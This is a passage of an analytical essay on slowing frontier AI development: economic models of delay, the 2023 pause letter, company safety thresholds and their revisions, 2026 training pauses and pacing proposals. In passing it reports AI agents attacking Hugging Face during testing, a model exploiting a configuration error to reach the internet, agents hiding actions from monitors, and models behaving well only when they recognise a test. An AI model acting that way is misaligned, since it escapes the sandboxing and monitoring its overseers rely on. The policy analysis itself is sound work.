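With *γ* at 2 or 3, even infinite wealth justifies only a small gamble, because it adds little to a life that is already comfortable. The prospect of longer lives justifies a much bigger gamble. Jones assumes that AI would halve a death rate of 1 per cent a year, doubling life expectancy to 200 years. People then weigh a risk of death against a lower death rate, and growing richer does not make the extra years less valuable.

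Jones also tries a much lower discount rate, which gives future generations more weight. This can strengthen the case for either caution or speed, depending on how much AI improves health. In the infinite-consumption case with *γ* at 2, the acceptable risk falls from 7 to 3 per cent if AI does nothing for health, but rises from 30 to 91 per cent if it halves the death rate.

In this model, society cannot make AI safer by waiting, though Jones recognises that delay could be best while the risk is still falling. Houlden's 2024 post, *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'*, adds that possibility, and correcting the post's code in August 2025 revealed cases where a pause is worthwhile.

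### Timing for the people alive now

Nick Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) focuses on saving lives. Bostrom, a philosopher whose earlier work did much to draw attention to the dangers of superintelligence, compares developing it to risky surgery for a fatal condition. About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence might cure ageing. He deliberately counts only people who already exist.

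It begins with a choice between launching now and never launching. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If their yearly risk of death stayed at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400. Launching would then raise average life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 97 per cent.

Bostrom then allows safety work to reduce the risk over time. The best delay is:

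*t* = (1/*k*) × ln[*p*(*m* + *k*)/(*m* − *n*)]

In this formula, *p* is the risk of launching today and *k* is the rate at which safety work reduces that risk. The yearly death rate is *m* (1/40) before a successful launch and *n* (1/1,400) after it. If the logarithm is zero or negative, it is best to launch immediately.

The best delay depends heavily on whose lives count. Binder's earlier *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) compares the danger of launching AGI with the other dangers that build up while humanity waits. Suppose that only humanity's survival matters, and that other causes have a 0.1 per cent chance of ending it each year, an illustrative figure. The table shows the best delay on each view, starting from a 50 per cent risk of catastrophe.

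| Remaining risk that safety work removes each year | Counting people alive now | Counting only humanity's survival |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | No delay | 170 years |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 38 years |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 8 years |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 3 years |

On Bostrom's view, a long delay makes sense only when safety work is neither very slow nor very fast. If it is slow, most people alive today would die before it achieved much, and if it is fast, the work is soon finished. With 10 per cent progress, people following Bostrom's formula would launch AI at a risk of about 19 per cent, while those following the survival view would wait until the risk was below 1 per cent. The thresholds differ because Bostrom's formula counts ordinary deaths during the delay as a loss to the people who die, whereas the survival view leaves them out because they do not threaten humanity's existence.

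Discounting matters less here. A discount rate of 3 per cent lengthens the delay from 9.4 years to 11.3, because the centuries of extra life at stake count for less. If life after the launch would also be much better, discounting can shorten the delay instead, since impatient people want the better life sooner.

In later versions of the model, safety work can speed up once researchers have the finished AI to study. In many of these scenarios, it is best to reach that point quickly and then pause for months or a few years before full deployment, which Bostrom calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". If researchers can also test the AI, they should launch sooner when it passes and later when it fails, rather than fix the delay in advance.

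The paper drew angry replies. In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström reads it as a case for accelerating AI, a position he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Bostrom writes that the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. But several of its scenarios favour reaching the capability sooner than it would otherwise arrive, so Häggström's reading is not unfair.

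Other critics object to the 97 per cent figure, which implies that a small chance of a very long life is worth almost certain death. Bostrom agrees that few people would toss a coin between doubling their remaining years and dying at once. The paper adjusts for this using a figure from health economics, but in its simple example the adjustment lowers the threshold only to about 93 per cent. People alive now also care about what happens after them. Bostrom thinks that old people's concern for their grandchildren and young people's concern for their parents may roughly cancel out, but this leaves out anyone who simply wants humanity to continue.

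Bostrom also lists ways a pause could backfire, such as moving research into military programmes or creating an overhang (capability that developers could gain quickly once the pause ended). Critics answer that many of these problems come from a badly designed or poorly enforced pause. They are right, but a government considering a pause has to allow for the chance that its own will have those flaws.

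A more serious weakness is that nearly all the danger in Bostrom's model comes at launch. The pause is valuable in the model because researchers can safely study a finished AI that nobody has deployed. But OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during that kind of testing. If an AI is dangerous before its release, hurrying to build it and then pausing exposes people to much of the risk before the pause begins.

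### What a year of delay has to buy

The models are easier to compare if we use each to calculate how many percentage points a year's delay would have to cut from the risk of catastrophe to be worthwhile.

Suppose AI would raise economic growth from 2 to 10 per cent a year. Delaying it by a year would leave people about 8 per cent poorer at every later date. If a year of life is worth six years' consumption, as Jones estimates, the delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk of extinction by at least about 1.3 percentage points. On Bostrom's assumptions about ageing, it has to lower the risk by up to 2.4 points, because about that share of people would die during the year and miss the cure for ageing. If only humanity's survival counts and other dangers add 0.1 points to the risk of extinction each year, a reduction of 0.1 points is enough.

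These costs depend on assumptions about what AI will do. Evidence from past technologies is firmer but narrower. Gans cites a study by Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo, who found that patenting of medical implants fell by 35 per cent after a legal change threatened to widen liability for them. They compared implants with other medical devices to separate the effect of the threat from general trends in invention. The result measures lost inventions, not the resulting harm to patients or any injuries that the added caution prevented. Still, it shows that the threat of liability can slow a field considerably. Nuclear power gives a more direct estimate of lives lost to delay, because coal filled the gap.

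Whether a year could yield even one or two points depends on how much safety researchers would achieve in it. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, treats this as the central unknown. In Gan's model, a company divides its computing power between serving customers, developing stronger AI models and researching safety. Stronger AI models are more dangerous, but what the company learns about safety makes every later one safer.

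Gan takes the main numbers from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that wrote *AI 2027*. In the scenario, developing AI at full speed carries a 75 per cent chance of losing control of it permanently. A regulator wants to cap the monthly risk at around 1 per cent without delaying any advance by more than a year. To meet the cap, the company must cut the danger of its final model by a factor of 57, which takes at least 17 months of research even if all its computing power goes to safety. The regulator can meet both goals only if safety research is at least 57 per cent as productive as assumed in the scenario.

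Under one policy that can keep both promises, the company works only on safety at first and then develops its models at the original speed. Because computing power keeps growing, the company later needs a smaller share of it to take the same steps, and it can put the rest into safety. Even if research is only just productive enough for this policy to work, the risk falls to 8 per cent. Customers lose 13 per cent of the value of five years of AI services, including everything in the first two years.

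A fall from 75 to 8 per cent would justify a year's delay on any of the views above. If safety research achieved nothing, a year's delay would only give dangerous models more time to do harm, because a pause stops new models without making existing ones safer. Nobody has measured how much protection a month of safety research provides, so a regulator would have to set the limits before knowing how much the research would help.

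## The 2023 call for a pause and the companies' own thresholds

When people began calling for a slowdown in AI in 2023, no regulator had the power to set limits like those in Gan's model, so any slowdown had to come from the companies. In March, the signatories of an open letter asked them to pause training stronger models for six months. In September, the companies began publishing policies in which they promised stronger safeguards, or even a halt, once their models reached certain capabilities.

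### The open letter

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, organised the letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, the most capable model then available. The letter called on all AI laboratories to pause training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It called for the pause to be public and verifiable and to include every important developer, and for governments to impose a moratorium if the companies did not agree quickly.

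The signatories wanted companies and outside experts to use the pause to write shared safety protocols, which independent auditors would enforce. Meanwhile, governments would set up regulators, track large concentrations of computing power and decide who would be liable for harm caused by AI.

The first signatories included the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, Elon Musk, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak and the historian Yuval Noah Harari. More than 1,100 people had signed by 29 March, when Fortune (2023) reported that OpenAI, Microsoft and Google had not yet commented. The total eventually passed 31,000, but the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, whose companies would have had to stop, did not sign.

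The letter's boundary was less clear than that of the biologists' pause of 1974. The letter referred to models "more powerful" than GPT-4, while the organisers' *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) referred to "larger" ones. A model can be more powerful without being larger, and OpenAI had not disclosed GPT-4's size or how much computing power it had used. The 2023 letter also set no date for deciding whether to resume, and it said the new protocols should make AI "safe beyond a reasonable doubt", a standard nobody knew how to meet.

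No leading company announced a pause, and no government imposed one. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in April 2023 that the company was not yet training GPT-5, but he did not present this as a response to the letter. Google said in May that it was training its Gemini models. Musk launched his own AI company, xAI, in July. Within about a year, Google and Anthropic had released models that rivalled GPT-4.

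Six months after the letter, the public still had no model clearly stronger than GPT-4. A six-month pause would therefore have been short compared with the time between major models, and might have delayed the next generation only slightly.

### What the extra time would have been for

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, now wants the industry to slow down but still thinks the 2023 proposal made little sense. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) questions what researchers would have done with the extra time, since the models of 2023 could not act coherently as agents and were incapable of serious deception or cyberattacks. He argues that using them to learn how to control dangerous AI would have been like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. But he thinks current models can teach researchers a great deal, and that an extra year or two of work on them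 could greatly reduce the risk.

Amodei claims that a pause in 2023 would have meant waiting and learning almost nothing. Waiting without learning has no value in the economic models of the last section. The July 2026 incident supports his claim, because investigators could not have learned what they did from those agents by studying a chatbot that only answered questions.

But the letter's signatories had asked for more than laboratory research. They also wanted auditors, liability rules and a register of large computing clusters, none of which requires a model that misbehaves. At Asilomar, biologists made progress on containment without finding out how dangerous their experiments were. Amodei's second reason for slowing down now, that society needs time for public deliberation, also applied in 2023.

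An early pause would also have come before AI became more deeply entrenched. ChatGPT was less than four months old when the letter appeared. By the summer of 2026, about 40 per cent of the stock market's value was tied to AI, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. After carrying out one pause, companies and governments might also have found a second easier to organise.

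This reply has some merit, but six months is very little time to create a regulator. Britain set up what became AISI in 2023 without a pause, so governments did not need one to start building institutions early. Rules written then would also have needed heavy revision because they would have been designed for chatbots.

Amodei is probably right that a pause would have taught researchers little about dangerous agents. Governments could still have used it to prepare for a later pause, but the letter included no way to ensure that they would.

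### Deciding on the response before the evidence arrives

A company that uses a capability threshold does not have to choose a date. It describes a dangerous ability, decides what it will do if a model acquires it, and then tests its models for it. For example, Anthropic has a threshold for models that could significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree make a chemical or biological weapon capable of catastrophic damage. If a model crosses this threshold, Anthropic requires stronger protection against theft and filters that block dangerous answers.

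This partly addresses the information problem, because nobody has to predict whether or when a dangerous ability will appear. If it never does, the company loses little. People can also agree on the response before anyone has a finished product to sell, when being cautious means giving up less. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve companies that had published policies of this kind, including Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and xAI.

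But companies still need to predict progress, because a model can cross a threshold between tests. Anthropic's first policy therefore called for a safety margin, with tests meant to provide a warning while a model was still a sixfold increase in effective compute away from danger. Effective compute is computing power adjusted for improvements in algorithms. If it grows ninefold a year, an illustrative rate that Anthropic uses, a model would cross that margin in about ten months. If progress were twice as fast, effective compute would grow 81-fold a year and the margin would last about five months. In 2024, Anthropic admitted that its methods could not reliably predict how far a model was from a threshold, and dropped the fixed margin.

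### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes it as a commitment "not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. Anthropic would pause if a model was about to reach the next level before the safeguards were ready.

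The company changed the policy several times before rewriting it in 2026. In October 2024 it stopped treating an AI's ability to copy itself and survive without human help as an automatic trigger for stricter safeguards, because it had concluded that the level of ability it had chosen did not justify them. It also added a threshold for AI that could speed up AI research, and lengthened the interval between full rounds of tests from three months to six so that staff could do the tests properly. In March 2025 it dropped a promise to define the tests for each new level before its models reached the level below.

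In May 2025 Anthropic activated its third level of safeguards, ASL-3, for the first time. That same month it narrowed the ASL-3 security standard, which no longer required protecting models from sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that the dangers at this level came mainly from large numbers of outside users, and that few employees could steal a model. The argument is reasonable, but outsiders had good reason to be suspicious of the timing.

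The rewrite of February 2026 went much further. Anthropic dropped the commitment to pause and divided its rules into things it would do regardless of its rivals and things it recommended for the whole industry. Anthropic (2026) gives three main reasons:

- *The tests were ambiguous.* Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer show that the risk was low, but passing them did not show that the risk was high. Laboratory trials with human participants took so long that stronger models were available by the time they finished.
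- *Governments had not followed.* Anthropic had hoped that models crossing its thresholds would persuade governments to act, but politicians had become more interested in competitiveness.
- *One company could not meet the highest standards.* The research organisation RAND had described the security needed to stop the most capable states from stealing a model as "currently not possible".

Anthropic also argued that if a careful company stopped while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace. Semafor quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

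In return, Anthropic promised to publish a list of nonbinding safety goals and, every three to six months, a report on its models' risks, with outside review in some cases. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that the company did not lower any safeguards already in place. The blogger Zvi writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers nevertheless thought Anthropic had broken its word. Earlier versions of the policy had allowed looser rules if a rival went ahead without similar safeguards, but many people had understood the promise to pause as unconditional.

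Collingridge would have wanted rules like these to be easy to revise. But a company can revise a rule because it has learned that the rule was mistaken, or because the rule has become burdensome to follow. The 2024 change to the self-copying threshold looks like the first kind of revision. The end of the promise to pause was partly the second kind, since competition was already an obvious danger in 2023, and the point of fixing a response in advance is to make it harder to abandon under pressure.

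Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) still commits the company to delay in some cases. If no competitor is close behind, Anthropic will hold back a "highly capable" model until it can make a strong case for safety. If all competitors with comparable models can make such a case, it will also delay if necessary to match their safety. A promise would probably matter most when a careless rival is close behind, but in that case Anthropic says only that it would strongly consider pausing.

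The definition of "highly capable" has also been hard to settle. A model qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed for reasons that plausibly include automated research. In July 2026 Anthropic clarified that steady or slowing progress would not count, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. Two months later, Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about that summer, mainly because AI was helping to build AI.

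### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI first published its *Preparedness Framework* in December 2023. Under the April 2025 version, OpenAI will not release a model with a "High" capability until it has sufficiently reduced the risk. For a "Critical" capability, the framework requires safeguards during development as well.

Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, report that the 2025 revision removed persuasion from the capabilities that could trigger these rules. The revision also let OpenAI adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards (OpenAI, *Our updated Preparedness Framework*, 2025). An online critique, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, complained that the company had not made clear how much assurance its safeguards against misuse had to provide. Without such a standard, a company can judge any safeguards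 sufficient and still keep its promise.

The critique also called the Critical threshold for cyberattacks extremely high. A model reaches that threshold if it can, without human help, find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and write working attacks. OpenAI's Astra model reached it less than a year and a half later. In August 2026, OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework because its models were approaching or reaching levels that had seemed remote when it first described them, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

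Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, followed in May 2024 with thresholds for autonomy, biology, cyberattacks and AI research. In February 2025 it added rules on models that deceive their developers. That September, five months after OpenAI dropped its threshold for persuasion, Google DeepMind (2025) added one for harmful manipulation.

In April 2026 Google DeepMind introduced a lower set of levels, which require assessment and proportionate safeguards before a model reaches the main thresholds. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* explains that it also raised its security standard for misuse risks, adding protection against insiders. These revisions mostly tightened the rules, whereas Anthropic gave up its strongest commitment. They cover when Google DeepMind must examine a risk and how well it must protect a model, but they don't by themselves slow its research.

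### When companies did slow down

The best test of these policies is whether they ever delayed anything. A threshold did lead Anthropic to add safeguards in May 2025, but the company could do so at reasonable cost and without a halt. The clearest delays came in 2026.

| Date in 2026 | What the company held back | Main cause |
|---|---|---|
| April | Anthropic kept its Claude Mythos model from general release | Abilities found in testing |
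| July | OpenAI stopped research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access | Accident |
| 7 August | OpenAI paused work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules | Threshold |
| By 18 August | OpenAI had paused some training for two weeks and put its largest planned run on hold | Accident and threshold |
| Early September | OpenAI released Astra to selected organisations, for defensive use | Threshold |
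| September | OpenAI paused training of its most capable models for 11 days | Accident |
| Late September | OpenAI withdrew a planned release | Security concerns, probably linked to the accident |

Mythos had found security flaws that went unnoticed in widely used software for nearly twenty years. Anthropic's policy has thresholds for weapons, sabotage and automated research but none for cyberattacks, so the decision seems to have rested on the company's judgment and is better evidence for trusting its managers than for trusting its thresholds.

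OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, on the latest models intended for release. This was narrower than Altman suggested when he said that the July incident forced OpenAI to pause training. On 18 August, the company was still holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it tested its safeguards on smaller ones. It attributed the slowdown to the July incident, the early results from Astra and rapid progress in its own research.

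The threshold, written years earlier, had a clearer effect on Astra itself, where it worked as intended. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company paused any work on the model that fell short of its new security rules because it could not rule out a Critical rating.

OpenAI confirmed the rating on 1 September and released Astra within days, about four weeks after the first warning. ITmedia NEWS's *OpenAI、「GPT-6 Astra」を一部組織向けに公開 サイバー能力が初の「Critical」に* (2026) reports that the released version was limited to defensive uses, and that OpenAI would open the advanced functions in stages through a programme for defenders.

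But the threshold did not prevent the July accident. The framework required safeguards during development only for models rated Critical, and OpenAI had given GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, the lower rating of High. After the accident, OpenAI extended its monitoring of models at least as capable as Sol to cover all reinforcement learning and all tests involving tools. It estimates that this monitoring uses about 20 per cent as much computing power as the activity being monitored.

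The September pause began after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. It lasted 11 days and ended on 1 October, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026). During the pause, *OpenAI pulls new AI model release following widespread security worries* (Hale, 2026) reported that OpenAI had withdrawn a release and that GPT-6.1 would probably be late.

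No company gave a commercial reason for these delays, though companies have an incentive to attribute any delay to caution. Commercial pressure is easier to see in how short the delays were. OpenAI said the new security work had brought great cost and delays to its research, and every extra week gave its competitors a chance to catch up.

OpenAI had an answer to Amodei's question about what to do with the time. During the September pause, it set teams of agents to break out of their restricted environments, and fixed the previously unknown flaws they found. BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the agents also discovered a weakness in Brotli, a data-compression tool that many websites use. In a review earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research had found a flaw that could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from OpenAI's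 monitors. OpenAI told the two organisations that it had fixed every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but by late October, three weeks after training resumed, they had not verified the fixes.

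## The 2026 proposals to slow AI research

A company that pauses alone loses ground to its rivals. On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, more than a thousand employees of AI companies published a statement asking for a way to slow down together. By early December, other writers had described what such a slowdown might involve and estimated how much time it would gain.

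### What the July statement asked for

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026) said that the leading companies might be close to automating AI research, and that AI capabilities could then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control them. It said society might need "the option to buy time", but that competition discouraged every company and country from slowing down alone. Its signatories therefore asked the US government to back international work on the technical and legal means of slowing frontier AI development across all companies and countries.

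The signatories did not ask anyone to slow down yet. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them. He said they wanted the ability to slow down later, with a third party checking that everyone did, not a pause.

*Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* roughly estimates that about 10 per cent of Anthropic's staff signed the statement, along with 3 per cent of OpenAI's and 2 per cent of Google DeepMind's. Many signatories were senior, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, so the statement is better evidence of what research leaders think than of what employees in general think.

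In the terms of the control dilemma, the signatories wanted to move *P*, the date after which acting becomes too difficult, later. If the means of slowing down already exist when the evidence arrives, a government can still act when it would otherwise be too late. People who disagree about the danger could sign the same text because preparing these means does not commit anyone to using them. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to halt the development of superintelligence, thought the text far too mild. Soares wrote that if engineers disagreed as much about whether a bridge would fall, the authorities would close it immediately.

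The statement also left open what slowing down would involve. Nearly four months later, Leicht (2026) complained in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that nobody knew what pacing meant, so opponents accused its supporters of wanting things they did not want.

### Four designs

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* describes most of the options now under discussion. The project's staff wrote it in about a week and called it tentative. The bluntest option is a temporary halt to all work that makes frontier models more capable, including models that only a company's own staff use. A government could enforce the halt by making companies spend all their computing power on serving customers. People would keep their AI services and companies would keep their revenue, but no chips would be left for training.

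A company could prepare for the halt by generating training data in advance. During the halt, it could sell model access to a friendly firm, which would use the model to produce training data and give that data to the company. The Project would therefore bar companies from buying AI-generated data and from training on what their customers do. Neither rule would stop engineers from finding more efficient ways to run models, which would let the same chips do more once the halt ended.

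A research compute cap lets research continue with less computing power. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, describe how one could work. A company logs every job on its chips, sorts the jobs by whether they help make models more capable, and converts the hours on different chips into a common unit. It then publishes the totals, which an independent auditor checks. In their example, a company uses 64 per cent of its computing power for capability research and 19 per cent for customers. They discuss capping capability research at 15 per cent.

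Sorting the jobs is the weak point, because safety research often makes models more useful as well. Larsen and Dean would count any job that improves capabilities at all, but admit they have no precise definition. A company could also hide chips or misreport what it was using them for.

The AI Futures Project's earlier version would require companies to devote at least 70 per cent of their computing power to customers and 25 per cent to safety research, and to publish the code and results of the safety research. This would discourage them from relabelling capability research as safety research, because they would fund the work alone and share the benefits with their rivals. But companies would also keep their best secret methods out of their safety experiments, which might make the experiments less relevant to their real models.

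Under a waiting period, a company may train and sell a new model but may not use it to improve later models until a set time has passed. The Project suggested nine months. Customers would have each model before the company's researchers could use it to build the next one, so society would get more warning than it does now.

Auditors would have to decide which uses count as AI research, and an engineer's request to speed up a slow program might or might not count. If the rule covers only models that are much more capable than the last, a company can avoid the rule by improving its models in many small steps.

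The last option would make permission depend on a safety case. Several outside assessors, with the same access as employees, would estimate the chance that a company's work over a coming period would lead to an irreversible AI takeover. The government would average their estimates and require the company to keep the average below a limit.

The Project's example is a risk limit of roughly 1 per cent a month. If three companies each ran that risk for 17 months, the total risk would reach 40 per cent, about the level the Project thinks the United States could achieve while staying ahead of China. The Project admits that this is enormously high. American aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. A company can get around this design only by persuading the assessors, which would be easier with a model that behaves well whenever it recognises a test.

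### Amodei's waiting period

Amodei (2026) became a prominent supporter of a waiting period at the end of November. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", but proposes a five-part law that includes risk assessments, outside testing and a speed limit on recursive self-improvement.

*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), the AI Futures Project's reply, quotes the text of the speed limit. Amodei regards recursive self-improvement as a spectrum. At one end, companies use AI to write code for filtering data, which they have done for years and which Amodei considers unremarkable. At the other end, a model would build its successor without any human understanding how. The waiting period would set a limit between these extremes. It would last 60 to 90 days at first, and a qualified agency could lengthen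 it substantially. Amodei compares it to a control rod, which slows the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor.

Anthropic has begun with a much shorter delay, promising not to use a new frontier model for capability research in the first 14 days after training it (quoted in Häggström, 2026, *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*). Amodei describes the promise as an experiment.

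The company had also postponed the start of its next model's pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of text. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the announcement. The delay is at least six weeks, from November to January, and Anthropic wanted the time mainly to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment. Amodei says no security incident caused the delay, and he calls six weeks very substantial because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

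One reader of that post asked whether Anthropic had reached a natural gap between pretraining runs and would use the chips for later stages of training. Outsiders cannot tell, but audited disclosures like those Larsen and Dean propose would help, because they would show whether Anthropic's research computing fell during those weeks.

Amodei hopes that other companies will copy such measures, and says they often adopt a practice after Anthropic's new recruits tell them it was their reason for joining. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) replies that a company racing to build superintelligence also draws its rivals into that race. Amodei concedes part of this, writing that being ahead "also accelerates the field".

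### How much time each measure would buy

Lifland estimated the effect of the waiting periods with the AI Futures Project's forecasting model. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the latest version of the same model to estimate the effect on when superintelligence arrives. Larsen and Dean roughly estimated the effect of a compute cap.

| Measure | What it delays | Estimated delay | Estimate by |
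|---|---|---|---|
| Wait of 60–90 days | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months | Lifland |
| Wait of 60–90 days | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5–5 months | Lifland |
| Wait of 60 days | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |
| Wait of 14 days | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
| Wait of 14 days | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks | Lifland |
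| Wait of 14 days | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| Pretraining delay of six weeks | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days | Lifland |
| Research compute cap of 15% from January 2027 | Rapid self-improvement | About a year | Larsen and Dean |

Lifland's figures are medians from very wide distributions. For the 60 to 90 day estimate, Lifland generously assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement, although Amodei's text covers only models with "significantly greater capabilities". The shorter wait gains the time shown only if Anthropic keeps to it throughout the period of rapid progress. Lifland also thinks 2–3 days is slightly too low for the pretraining delay. The figure is small because research continues in the meantime.

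A waiting period buys less than one might expect because researchers carry on with the previous model. Suppose each new model makes research *r* times faster than the one before. During a wait of *w* days, the company does only *w*/*r* days' worth of work at the new speed, so the wait costs it:

*w* × (1 − 1/*r*) days

If a new model makes research 25 per cent faster, a 60-day wait delays research by 12 days. If the model doubles the speed, the delay is 30 days. Häggström assumes six more models before humans lose control and calculates that Anthropic's 14-day wait would delay that loss by 84 days in total. His figure assumes that research stops completely during each wait. If it continues at half speed, the total delay is 42 days, which is close to Gould and Bostock's result.

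An advantage of this design is that it slows research most when each model greatly speeds up work on the next, which is when people worried about recursive self-improvement most want a slowdown. When AI contributes little to AI research, *r* in the formula is close to 1 and the wait barely slows research. The AI Futures Project points out that sceptics of rapid self-improvement could accept such a rule because they expect it to have little effect.

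But in September, Amodei justified slowing down by what researchers could do with an extra year or two, and the waiting period would give them only four months. The compute cap comes closer, but Larsen and Dean think even a year would probably be too short and should be used to set up a more durable system.

Simulations with a modified version of the AI Futures Project's model suggest that a much deeper cut, leaving a company with a tenth of its research compute, would slow its progress by a factor of about six, with an 80 per cent interval of 3.5 to 8. Research compute here means the chips used for experiments, training and AI agents doing research. The slowdown is less than tenfold because the company keeps its best model and continues to find ways to get more out of each chip.

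A cap set as a share of total computing power loosens as the total grows. If a company doubles its chips every year, 15 per cent of its chips in two years will equal 60 per cent of what it has today. The company in Larsen and Dean's example would then have almost as much research compute as it had before the cap. A limit fixed at today's amount would not loosen.

### Why the models can differ

All of these estimates rely on the same family of models or on its authors' judgment, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) starts from different assumptions. It examines the time horizon of AI agents, which is how long people take to do the software tasks that the agents can complete with a 50% success rate. From 2019 to 2025 this time horizon doubled about every seven months, while the computing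 power used for research also grew exponentially.

In their model, better algorithms come only from experiments, and experiments need chips, so task length grows in proportion to the growth of computing power. If computing power grew half as fast, task length would double every 14 months instead of every seven. Going from one-hour tasks to tasks that take a working month requires more than seven doublings, which would take over eight and a half years instead of a little over four.

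Based on OpenAI's forecast that its computing will grow more slowly, Whitfill and colleagues project that AI will manage month-long tasks with 50 per cent reliability in 2033 rather than 2029. They project a seven-year delay for 80 per cent reliability.

The researchers tested one prediction of the theory on two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, in which the developers varied computing power but kept the methods nearly constant. The length of tasks the models could complete rose with computing power much as predicted, though it levelled off somewhat at the top. The researchers call the evidence limited, and it cannot show what happens when AI itself does the research.

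The main disagreement is over whether a "software-only singularity" is possible, in which AI systems that do research improve AI faster and faster without more chips. Whitfill and colleagues assume it is not. If they are right, chips are the bottleneck and a compute cap is powerful, but a waiting period achieves nothing because it only restricts which AI does the research. If AI systems can make up for scarce chips, a waiting period matters more and a cap is less effective.

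Measuring how much each new model speeds up research would help show which view is closer to the truth. In the summer of 2026, Fist and Khan of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, judged the evidence unclear. Anthropic's own figures suggested an acceleration, but an independent index from Epoch AI, a research group, showed none as of August. Anthropic's 14-day experiment could provide better data, because its researchers will repeatedly have to work with an older model while a newer one is ready.

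### Whether a slowdown stores up a surge

Critics of a slowdown often say that it creates an overhang, so that progress comes in a burst when the limit ends. According to AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang*, this objection assumes that companies can quickly catch up to where they would have been without the limit, that the limit will end suddenly or companies will find a way around it, and that a delayed burst is worse than steady progress.

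Companies probably could make up some of the lost ground. The chips that serve customers can also train models, so a company released from a 15 per cent cap on research's share of its compute could return to 64 per cent and more than quadruple its research compute almost at once. But training a very large model goes better for a company that has recently trained a slightly smaller one, and a company held back for a year lacks that experience. It may also have earned less, attracted less investment and lost researchers. AI Impacts concludes that catch-up would be partial. If a company made up half of the ground lost in a 12-month halt, the halt would still delay it by six months.

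The people who design the limit largely determine whether it ends suddenly. It could do so if the law expires on a fixed date, a court strikes it down, or legislators panic about a foreign rival. A fixed date was useful at Asilomar because it forced scientists to make a decision, but an AI cap that expired on a fixed date would encourage a surge. A regulator could instead set a date for its decision and then raise the cap in steps, as NIH relaxed its recombinant DNA rules after 1978.

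The last assumption is the strongest part of the objection. Time is probably most valuable when AI is close to being dangerous, because researchers can then study models that resemble the dangerous ones. A burst would shorten that stage, but researchers would be better prepared for it if they had used the delay to improve security and monitoring.

Overhang is therefore a serious problem for a long halt or a strict cap that ends all at once, but a small one for a waiting period, which delays each model by only a few months. The problem also grows over time, because unused research capacity builds up as companies buy more chips. The AI Futures Project calls this capacity "dry tinder" and worries about it more for international agreements, which might last for years.

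### Compute caps or safety cases

In August the AI Futures Project thought that well-run safety cases would be ideal. A cap at a constant share of computing power causes most of its delay while AI is still fairly weak, but a safety case can slow a company down when the danger is greatest. It also rewards safety measures other than slowing down. A company that caught a model sabotaging its work would have to withdraw it, and one that used a safer design whose reasoning people could read might be allowed to go faster.

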